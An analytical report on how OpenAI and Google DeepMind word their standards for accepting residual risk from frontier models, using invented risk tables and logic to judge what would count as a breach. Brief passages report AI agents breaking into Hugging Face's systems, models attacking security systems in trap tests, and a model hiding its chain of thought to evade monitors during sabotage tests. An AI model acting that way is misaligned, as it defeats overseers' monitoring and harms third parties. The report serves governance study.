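# How frontier AI developers word the standard for accepting residual risk

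## What residual risk is and how to read a standard for accepting it

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and manages severe risks from its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and a system that escapes human control. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed in December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

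Beyond those twelve, coverage is patchy. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recorded no published framework at three leading Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. It also urged the French company Mistral to publish a full framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* had listed Mistral among the Seoul signatories without a framework.

METR defines these documents by their purpose, which is to ensure that the risks of developing and deploying frontier models "are kept at an acceptable level". "Acceptable" is hard to define, and its meaning now matters legally because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what would constitute a violation.

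### From threat scenario to decision

Suppose a developer worries that a person with a basic science degree could follow a model's advice and produce a known pathogen. This is a threat scenario, a path from something the model can do to harm in the world. The developer works out the least ability a model would need to make the scenario possible and sets that as a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires safeguards. Testers then run evaluations to find out whether a new model has reached the threshold. They give the model relevant questions, tasks and tools, and try hard to draw out everything it can do, because a determined misuser would. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the capability thresholds, because a model could reach a capability threshold between two rounds of testing.

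If the model falls short of the threshold, the process mostly ends there, because developers reason that a model without the ability cannot contribute much to the harm. If it reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, account monitoring, limits on who gets access, and security around the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without the safeguards). The developer then estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to proceed. If it decides not to, it returns to the safeguards and repeats the process until it accepts the risk or shelves the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in general risk-management standards.

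Google calls the stages risk identification, inherent risk assessment, risk mitigation, residual risk assessment and risk acceptance determination. In the last stage, the acceptance standard is the wording that defines when the remaining risk is low enough to proceed, and an acceptance determination is the developer's decision that a particular model meets that standard.

In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, nine contain capability thresholds, all twelve contain safeguards on deployment, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. None of the nine common elements METR tracks is a statement of how much remaining risk is acceptable, even though METR's own definition depends on that. The comparison is also dated because it used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, which the companies have since replaced.

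Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observe that a capability threshold is already a kind of acceptance criterion, because the developer may go ahead if the model is below the threshold or adequate safety measures are in place. For a model above the threshold, the decision therefore depends on what counts as "adequate".

### Inherent and residual risk

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose with no safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines residual risk as "risk remaining after protective measures have been taken" (*residual risk*, 2013). A note to that entry separates the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk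 that remains after the user's. The difference matters for AI too, because a company that builds on someone else's model can add safeguards, and one that downloads the weights can remove them.

In symbols, residual risk is a sum over threat scenarios:

$$R_{\text{residual}} = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that scenario $i$ happens within a stated period, given the safeguards, and $s_i$ is its severity in a common unit such as deaths. Inherent risk is the same sum calculated as if there were no safeguards.

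Take an invented model with two scenarios, and safeguards that work against only one of them.

| Scenario | Deaths if it happens | Yearly probability, no safeguards | Yearly probability, with safeguards | Expected deaths per year, no safeguards | Expected deaths per year, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin attack | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Attack on a hospital network | 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
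| Total | | | | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The safeguards have removed about three quarters of the risk, and most of what remains comes from the hospital attack, which they don't address. The table doesn't establish whether the remaining 0.6 expected deaths a year is acceptable. The model would meet a limit of one but not a limit of 0.1. The developer might argue that attackers could use a rival's model instead, so 0.55 of the 0.6 would happen anyway and this release adds only 0.05. It might also point to medical research that the model speeds up.

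The figure for the toxin attack also depends on the safeguards working. If somebody publishes a way around them that makes the attack ten times more likely, its probability rises to 1 in 2,000 and the total rises to 1.5, so a model that met a limit of one no longer meets it. A developer that wants protection against this kind of error leaves a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the level of risk it judges acceptable and the level it measures.

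Choosing the limit is therefore a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues break it into three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Standards bodies have also long treated the limit as a value judgement. Electropedia (2013) defines *tolerable risk* as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

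The sum also has weaknesses. It covers only the scenarios people thought of, and Stelling and colleagues found no commitment in nine of the twelve frameworks to look for unknown ones. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death, whereas regulators more often limit fatalities by setting several pairs of probability and severity. It also needs a common unit, which is hard to find for deaths, stolen money and eroded trust. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers tend to judge each risk separately and leave the total implicit, so it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

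According to Stelling and colleagues, none of the twelve frameworks expressed the tolerable level of risk as severity times probability. The formula is still useful for reading them, because readers can check which part of it an acceptance standard specifies.

### Five questions to ask of an acceptance standard

1. **What quantity does the standard limit?** It might be expected harm, the probability of one scenario, or the share of attacks that beat the filters.
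2. **Compared with what?** An absolute standard counts all the risk the model poses. A marginal standard counts only what the model adds to the risk from other available models and tools, so it needs a baseline, a picture of the world without the model. The invented model poses 0.6 on an absolute count and 0.05 on a marginal one.
3. **At what level?** The level can be a number, as in aviation, or an adjective such as "low". It can also be a rule for when to stop: British safety law asks for risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means that further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.
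4. **Judged by whom?** In safety-critical industries, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains, a designated "risk owner" decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. At frontier developers the final say typically belongs to the company's own executives. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the level. They add that a level fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to reason its way to "acceptable" afterwards, though it also gives the company a motive to produce low estimates.
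5. **What observation would contradict a claim that the standard is met?** *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a good test here: a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it. If they could all look at the same evidence and honestly differ, it is hard to say what would count as a contradiction.

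An invented standard that answers all five is "We will release the model only if an outside team, given two weeks, succeeds in fewer than 1% of its attempts to get past the safeguards." The quantity is the success rate of attacks, in absolute terms. The level is 1%, the outside team is the judge, and three successes in a hundred attempts would contradict the claim. Stelling and colleagues found no measurable limit of this kind in any of the twelve frameworks. Newer versions appear to have the same problem. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute complained that updated frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

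### What a standard can limit, and who could see a breach

The invented standard is precise, but it limits the success rate of attacks, not the amount of harm. A model could meet it and still be too dangerous to release if enough people attack it. Acceptance standards differ widely in what they apply to, and this determines how easily anyone outside the company could notice a breach. A breach here means conduct that fails to meet the standard's wording, whether or not harm follows.

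| What the standard limits | Invented wording | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome | "The yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack using the model will stay below 1 in 1,000." | A trustworthy estimate above the limit |
| A property of the safeguards | "Fewer than 1% of expert attacks will get past the filters." | Repeated successful attacks on the released model |
| The quality of an argument | "We will release only with a convincing case that the risk is low." | A gap that competent reviewers agree is serious |
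| A procedure | "Outside testers will have two weeks with the model before release." | Records showing they had three days |

Breaches of an outcome standard are the hardest to detect. If the true yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 100, ten times the limit in the table, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without an attack. An attack would not prove a breach either, because a 1-in-1,000 event sometimes happens. Any dispute over a breach would therefore be about estimates, and the developer holds most of the data.

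Safeguards on a public product are easier for outsiders to test, since anyone with an account can attack them. How much a successful attack proves depends on the standard's wording. One success refutes "no attack will succeed" but is only weak evidence against "robust". Outsiders can test a company's internal safeguards only if the company invites them. In early 2026, at Anthropic's invitation, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

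When a standard concerns an argument, outsiders need to be able to read the argument before they can judge whether it meets the standard. Developers often call such an argument a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's arguments, including its report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer can show that a step does not follow or that the evidence is thin. Experts can still disagree about whether such flaws stop the whole argument from being "convincing", and the developer can usually find an expert who is convinced.

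Procedures leave the clearest evidence of whether a company followed them. Most of that evidence is in internal records, but outsiders can also check a procedure that ends in publication. For example, Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (the customary document describing a model and its test results), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. However, a company can follow a procedure perfectly and still achieve little. It can hold a promised outside audit on time but choose auditors who lack the expertise to find anything.

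Auditors could make more of this visible. Stelling and colleagues distinguish audits that check whether the developer followed its procedure from those that check whether its controls work and those that check whether it assessed the risks correctly. These audits cover three rows of the table reasonably well, but an auditor can offer only a better estimate of the outcome itself.

### Three different accusations

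Critics who call a release irresponsible may mean that the risk was too high, that the developer broke its own commitments, or that it misreported what it did. Any of these can be true without the others. If a developer's framework allows one expected death a year, a release with 0.6 expected deaths a year complies with it, but a critic can still think 0.6 is far too many. A developer that skips a promised test of a harmless model breaks its commitment without endangering anyone.

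Misreporting is also separate from breaching a framework. If a developer announces two weeks of outside testing when the testers had three days, the announcement is false, but the release breaks no promise about testing unless the framework required it. A developer whose framework required two weeks breaches it by giving testers three days, even if it openly admits this.

Each accusation needs different evidence. To show that the risk was too high, a critic needs an estimate of it and a defensible view of what is acceptable. To show misreporting, the critic needs the developer's statement and a record of what it did. To show a broken promise, the critic needs that record and the text of the framework version that applied on the day. Versions now change fast. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework in February 2026, versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April, 3.3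 in May, and 3.4 after that.

The record of what a developer actually does is usually missing. Some developers may do more than they publish, and others may do less than they promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

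## OpenAI: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm

OpenAI's first acceptance standard, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 18, 2023), was based on risk scores. The framework had four levels of risk (low, medium, high and critical) in each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Testers were to score every model with and without safeguards. The score with safeguards determined whether OpenAI could deploy the model: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." OpenAI could continue developing a model only if that score was "high" or below.

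In cybersecurity, for example, a "high" model could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, while a "medium" one might make a skilled attacker twice as fast. OpenAI could release a "high" model once safeguards kept attackers from gaining more than that speed-up.

A breach of this rule would have been fairly easy to spot, because releasing a model with a published score of "high" would clearly have broken it. OpenAI also promised that independent third parties would audit the scores. The weakness was that OpenAI assigned the scores itself, using levels it had described only in words. In February 2025, OpenAI still presented the rule as current in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025).

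OpenAI dropped the rule two months later. In the change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated April 15, the company calls re-running capability tests on a model with safeguards a "flawed approach". It doesn't explain the flaw there, but two problems probably explain it. A model trained to refuse will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge until somebody finds a prompt that gets round the refusals, and other safeguards don't affect the test at all. For example, the beta allowed OpenAI to count restricting a model to trusted customers as a mitigation, which doesn't change how the model answers a tester.

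Version 2 drops "low" and "medium" and uses "High" and "Critical" to describe what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. The acceptance standard is now that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability. Severe harm means "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would fall below that threshold, although OpenAI notes that its other safety measures cover lesser harms. The framework no longer tracks persuasion. The three areas it now tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

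### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

To minimize a risk is to make it as small as possible. On its own, the word would require OpenAI to keep adding safeguards as long as any of them helped, and the surest way to minimize a model's risk is not to release it. "Sufficiently" lets OpenAI stop earlier, but OpenAI doesn't say what level of risk is low enough. The phrase is slightly odd, since a minimum doesn't come in degrees. It probably just means "reduce enough", because OpenAI writes "sufficiently reduce" and "sufficiently mitigated" elsewhere in version 2.

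"Enough" could still mean that the risk is below some ceiling, or that OpenAI has done everything it reasonably can. The two meanings can lead to different decisions about the invented model, which still poses 0.6 expected deaths a year with its safeguards in place. If the ceiling is one death a year, OpenAI can skip a cheap extra filter that would halve the risk, but a duty to do everything reasonable would require it. If the ceiling is 0.1 and the engineers have run out of ideas, OpenAI has to hold back a model that it could release under that duty.

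The text better supports reading "sufficiently minimize" as a ceiling on residual risk. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can find that the safeguards do not sufficiently minimize the risk and recommend changes, and the framework makes no exception for cases where nobody knows how to build better safeguards. The group does consider disruption when choosing a remedy, since it "will strive" to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". But the framework doesn't give a figure for the ceiling.

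When OpenAI announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised "stronger requirements for what it means" to sufficiently minimize a risk. The framework itself lists four things for the advisory group to base its judgement on: the model's capability, the risks in the threat model, the safeguards and how well they work, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group has to consider all four, but no finding on any of them would oblige it to reject a launch.

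The framework could include numbers in one place, where OpenAI commits to identifying a way to measure how well each safeguard works and "an efficacy threshold" for it. This comes close to the kind of measurable limit that Stelling and colleagues could not find in any framework. However, OpenAI sets these thresholds separately for each launch, and version 2 does not require it to publish them. For models beyond the High threshold, OpenAI promises the public "information about safeguards", which it may redact or summarize.

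### Which measures OpenAI requires

OpenAI sorts its safeguards by threat: misuse by people, misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), and theft or intrusion. For misuse and misalignment, it lists claims it could try to establish, with examples of safeguards and tests that could support them.

| Threat | What OpenAI would try to establish | Examples from version 2 | Status |
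|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Users can't get the dangerous help, or monitors stop them in time, or only trustworthy people have access | Refusal training, classifiers, identity checks; testing how often attackers succeed for a given effort, and how fast staff patch a known bypass | Illustrative |
| Misalignment | The model can't act alone, or has sound values, or follows instructions, or works under reliable oversight, or lacks the access it would need | Monitoring of the model's actions and reasoning, human approval, limits on internet access; training a deliberately hostile agent to see whether monitors catch it | Illustrative |
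| Theft or intrusion | Security controls hold against outsiders and insiders | Multi-factor authentication, least-privilege access, staff on call around the clock, third-party audits | Required for High models |

OpenAI asks only that one or more claims "sufficiently" address "all plausible known vectors", so one claim can be enough for each route to harm. This explanation of "sufficiently minimize" uses "sufficiently" again without defining it. Because it covers only known vectors, a route that nobody at OpenAI had thought of would not count against the company.

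OpenAI's table of capability thresholds requires misuse safeguards "meeting High standard" before the company releases a model with High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and it refers readers to an appendix for that standard. The appendix repeats that the safeguards should sufficiently minimize the risk and gives examples, which OpenAI warns readers not to take as "definitive or comprehensive". OpenAI therefore has to sufficiently minimize the risk, but it doesn't have to use any particular safeguard or run any particular test.

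Security is different, because OpenAI introduces its list with "We will require the following practices". Some items are too loose to check, such as embracing "Zero Trust principles", which give no user or device automatic trust. Others are definite, such as requiring multi-factor authentication. An employee account without it would breach the framework even if nothing were stolen, and the breach would appear in company records. OpenAI also promises to publish summaries of key findings from its security audits periodically, so an outsider could notice if none ever appeared.

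### How far High and Critical reach

A High capability significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, for instance, the model gives novices meaningfully more help in making known threats than the tools of 2021 did. A Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, such as helping an expert develop a novel agent comparable to the worst known pathogens. Broadly, models with High capability need safeguards before deployment, and those with Critical capability also need them during development.

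Models at the High level also need security controls while OpenAI is developing them. In cybersecurity, a High model needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. The complaint over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex concerns this requirement. For AI self-improvement, the table lists only security controls at the High level.

OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be good enough for Critical models. Version 2 therefore requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

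OpenAI faced a test of this rule in 2026 with Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It tightened its security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, the largest planned training run was still on hold, but some Astra training and evaluation was continuing under the new controls. The company also announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI had expected to make this update in advance, but it was still unfinished when the company needed it.

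OpenAI may have broken the halt rule, since by its own account it did not stop all development of Astra. But until September 1 it had said only that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, and it could argue that the controls it announced on August 7 were the missing Critical standard. Version 2 doesn't state where OpenAI has to specify that standard or who has to approve it. The commitment to "halt further development" therefore lasts only until OpenAI writes its own standard, which it can do as soon as it needs one, even though the commitment looks like the firmest in the document.

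### Who recommends and who decides

The Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, which under OpenAI's rules includes "accepting any residual risks". The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A safety committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

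OpenAI's leadership may reject the group's recommendations, so the chief executive could release a model whose safeguards the group had found inadequate. If the group was right, the release would still breach the rule that High models "must" have sufficient safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the chief executive had judged the safeguards sufficient and was entitled to make that judgement. The best evidence in such a dispute would be the group's reasoning, which OpenAI promises to document. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, but the public has no right to one.

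### If a rival releases a dangerous model

If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

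The argument for the clause is that once a rival's unfiltered model is available, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent few attacks and inconvenience legitimate users. But every other developer can reason the same way. Each can correctly conclude that relaxing its own safeguards adds almost no harm, because the means of causing it are already available elsewhere. If they all do so, no well-protected models will remain. The duty to keep stronger safeguards than the rival's limits this only a little, since weak safeguards are enough when the rival has none.

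Of the three conditions, the public acknowledgement is the easiest for outsiders to check. OpenAI would be in breach if it visibly relaxed its safeguards because of a rival and said nothing. Outsiders would find it harder to prove why it had relaxed them, because OpenAI already counts other companies' models as part of the baseline risk in its ordinary assessment of every launch, where none of the three conditions applies. An advisory group that gave a rival's release a lot of weight in that baseline could reach much the same result without any announcement.

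### The missing level of assurance

Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) welcomed version 2 as clearer about how evaluations and safeguards fit together, and as a big improvement on misalignment during internal use. But it objected that the sections on safeguards mostly lack any "level of assurance", meaning how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Version 2 requires the advisory group to be "confident", which it could be after a week of testing or after a year.

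OpenAI does not give its answer in one place. Its best-known phrase on the subject, "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", concerns whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI says it relies on judgment there because a poor test can produce a misleading score. It takes a similar approach to evidence about safeguards, and outside experts' opinions are "one part of the holistic evidence" that the advisory group considers. It also says that safeguards have to suit the particular risk and that many of the techniques need further research.

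These are good reasons not to fix a list of safeguards in advance, since a rule requiring a particular kind of classifier might be obsolete within months. They are weaker reasons for not specifying the level of assurance, because OpenAI could, for example, require a minimum amount of adversarial testing by experts for whatever safeguards it chose. It already sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. Publishing those thresholds before testing began would answer much of the criticism and still leave plenty of room for judgement.

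OpenAI has since moved somewhat towards the critics. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It is working on a framework to codify the practice.

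### "Acceptable levels" in the Frontier Governance Framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) announced it while describing the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, but the new document words the acceptance standard differently. Under it, OpenAI will reduce risks "to acceptable levels" and may deploy a model once the remaining risk "falls within acceptable levels", with allowance for "appropriate safety margins".

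The document gives one example of a safety margin. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. This precaution affects whether OpenAI applies safeguards. It doesn't allow for the possibility that the safeguards work less well than the tests suggest, which is the error that matters most for residual risk.

The more useful addition is OpenAI's promise to document why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For example, if a justification relied on monitoring a model's reasoning, OpenAI might record that it would no longer hold once models learned to hide their reasoning. Outsiders who could read this would know what to look for. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the whole justification, but it does publish details of its assessments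 in system cards, its name for model cards.

For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also commits to reassessing the risks and updating its report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for acceptance "has been materially undermined". Further training, new uses within OpenAI's systems or a serious incident could each undermine it. This commitment does not include withdrawing the model in the meantime.

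OpenAI appears to treat "acceptable" and "sufficiently minimize" as the same standard, which leaves each term defined only by the other and the permitted level of risk unstated. Both terms appear in a single sentence: if residual risks "exceed acceptable risk levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures "that sufficiently minimize risk". Read very literally, this would let OpenAI release a model whose risk was still above the acceptable level, provided that the company had minimized it sufficiently. The preceding sentence rules out that reading, because it makes acceptable levels the goal of all the safeguards. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group also already had the job of helping to keep residual risks "at acceptable levels".

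The two documents still apply that test to different harms. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which includes the attack that kills 200 people. It also covers harmful manipulation, which version 2 left out. Its passages on accepting risk do not mention rivals' models. The same release could therefore satisfy one document and breach the other, even if "low enough" means the same in both.

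### What an outsider sees: GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model. In the same announcement, it explained why it accepted the remaining risk: "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI released the model two days later.

The evidence in the announcement matches the claims that version 2 lists as examples. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small group of testers would at first get the most advanced hacking abilities. To test for misalignment, OpenAI set traps to see whether a model stuck on a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. It designed this test after its AI agents broke into the systems of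 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without its production safeguards, Sol went for the traps in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the working notes that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during acts of sabotage, it sometimes succeeded. On September 9, OpenAI expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, including the warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

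OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that count against it, but readers still can't tell why it judged the safeguards sufficient overall. Most of the main figures compare Astra with Sol, and a model that is much safer than its predecessor may still not be safe enough, particularly if it is also much better at hacking. The announcement doesn't state what refusal rate Astra had to reach. If the rate had been only 80%, OpenAI could have cited the classifiers and account monitoring that back up the refusals and reached the same conclusion. Readers also can't tell whether the weaker monitoring counted heavily against release, or hardly at all because the alignment results were better.

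For the same reason, it is hard to say what would refute the determination. If outsiders repeatedly got Astra to attack well-defended systems, that would be strong evidence against it. Under version 2, though, if there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing, OpenAI only has to check the information and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient.

Outsiders may soon have better access to the underlying evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The announcement came two and a half months after OpenAI had declared Astra's safeguards sufficient.

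## Google DeepMind: risk reduced to an "acceptable level"

OpenAI introduced the word "acceptable" mainly in its second framework. Google has based its acceptance standard on the same word since early 2025, but has changed the surrounding wording in every version.

Version 1.0 (May 17, 2024) set capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, and described "a spectrum of mitigation options" to go with them. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0 on February 4, 2025. Google now wanted a safety case for any model that had reached a critical level, showing that severe risks had been "minimised to an acceptable level". A corporate governance body had to approve the safety case before the model's general release. Like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", the phrase mixes two standards, reducing risk as far as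 possible and keeping it below a limit.

Google dropped "minimised" in version 3.0 (September 22, 2025), but the new wording was circular because the test for accepting a risk depended partly on whether the risk was acceptable. Google would accept a model past a misuse threshold if safeguards had brought the risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk", and one consideration in deciding this was "whether the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level". Google also introduced its conditions with "if, for example", which left room to accept a model on grounds it hadn't listed. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the new version, referred instead to reducing risks to "manageable levels".

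Version 3.1 (April 17, 2026) was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026. It removes "for example" and most of the circularity, and makes the acceptance decision a separate stage called the "risk acceptance determination", a term with roots in the European code of practice. It also adds a lower set of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". Of the two so far, one covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out the setting it is running in.

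### The acceptance rule, step by step

In section 1.3.5 of version 3.1, Google sorts models by the thresholds they have reached and gives each group its own conditions.

| Threshold reached | Deployment safeguards | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | No condition | No condition |
| Misuse, critical or tracked | Google judges that they have brought residual risk to an acceptable level | The recommended level is in place, or Google judges security adequate anyway, or it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks |
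| Machine learning research, critical | As for misuse | As for misuse |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | As for misuse, or Google judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful propensities | Google judges security adequate, or judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks |

The misuse rule matters most for public releases. In logical form it is

$$\text{acceptable} \iff D \land (S \lor A \lor B)$$

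where

- $D$ means that Google judges the deployment safeguards to have brought residual risk to an acceptable level;
- $S$ means that the weights have the recommended level of security;
- $A$ means that Google judges the security adequate on other grounds;
- $B$ means that Google judges the benefits of open release to outweigh the risks.

The double arrow slightly favors critics, because Google writes that it will deem a model acceptable "if" the conditions hold, which doesn't strictly mean that it will reject a model when they fail. Google closes this gap for deployment safeguards by saying elsewhere that external deployments take place "only after" an internal body has found the residual risk acceptable. It has no equally clear sentence for security, although it says the safeguards in the framework "will be required".

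A release breaches the rule if

$$\neg D \lor (\neg S \land \neg A \land \neg B)$$

A critic can therefore prove a breach by showing either that Google did not judge the deployment safeguards good enough or that none of the three security conditions holds. The first is hard to show because $D$ is about Google's judgement. Evidence of high risk shows that Google was wrong, but Google can be wrong and still have followed its rule. To prove a breach this way, the critic would have to show that Google never made the judgement or did not believe it, and the evidence for that would be in internal records.

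Of the four conditions, only $S$ describes something other than Google's opinion. If the rule were $D \land S$, a leaked audit showing that the weights lacked the recommended security would be enough to prove a violation. Suppose a well-informed critic has an 80% chance of obtaining such proof. Because of the first "or", the critic must also show that Google did not consider its security adequate on other grounds. Google can cite its existing safeguards, for example if they match those on other developers' models with similar capabilities. If the critic has an independent 10% chance of proving this second point, the overall chance falls to 8%.

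The second "or" makes little difference for a model that Google keeps on its own servers, because it would be odd to defend weak security by citing the benefits of open release when the weights aren't being released. If Google does release the weights openly, there is nothing left to protect from theft, so the critic has to dispute how Google weighed benefits against risks, and Google gives no method for that weighing. Google would still need to satisfy $D$, which should be difficult for a dangerous model because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

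Even $S$ is fairly loose. For misuse, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which builds on the second security level defined by the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its list of concrete measures, and gives only examples of what the extra protection "may include". OpenAI, by contrast, requires multi-factor authentication, which is easier to check. Google recommends no security level for the tracked level for biological and similar weapons, so a model that has reached only the tracked level has to rely on $A$ or $B$.

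### Four considerations without weights

Google bases $D$ on "considerations such as" these:

- **Effectiveness.** Tests may suggest that attackers are unlikely to get round the safeguards.
- **Scope.** A small private deployment may pose much less risk than a public one.
- **Other public models.** If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already available, Google's release may add little.
- **Past incidents.** If people have rarely attempted this kind of misuse, the safeguards "would not have to be so strong".

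Each consideration is sensible, and Google explains which way it should push the decision. But Google gives none of them a weight or a limit beyond which it must refuse a release. A reviewer who finds the safeguards weak could still accept a release because it is small or because a rival's model is worse. The considerations are also optional, since Google writes that the residual risk assessment "could take into account" factors like these. OpenAI's advisory group, by contrast, has to consider all four factors on its list.

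Past incidents are an especially weak guide to the risk from a new capability. If a model is the first that can do something dangerous, nobody has had the chance to misuse such a model, so one would expect no past incidents whether or not the danger is real.

The release of Gemini 4 Argon shows how much the decision to accept a risk can depend on the scope of a release. On September 30, 2026, Google said it would withhold the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google first gave it to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, without the usual guardrails, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Refusals and filters could hardly have been the main reason for accepting that risk, so Google presumably relied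 on the vetting and the small number of users.

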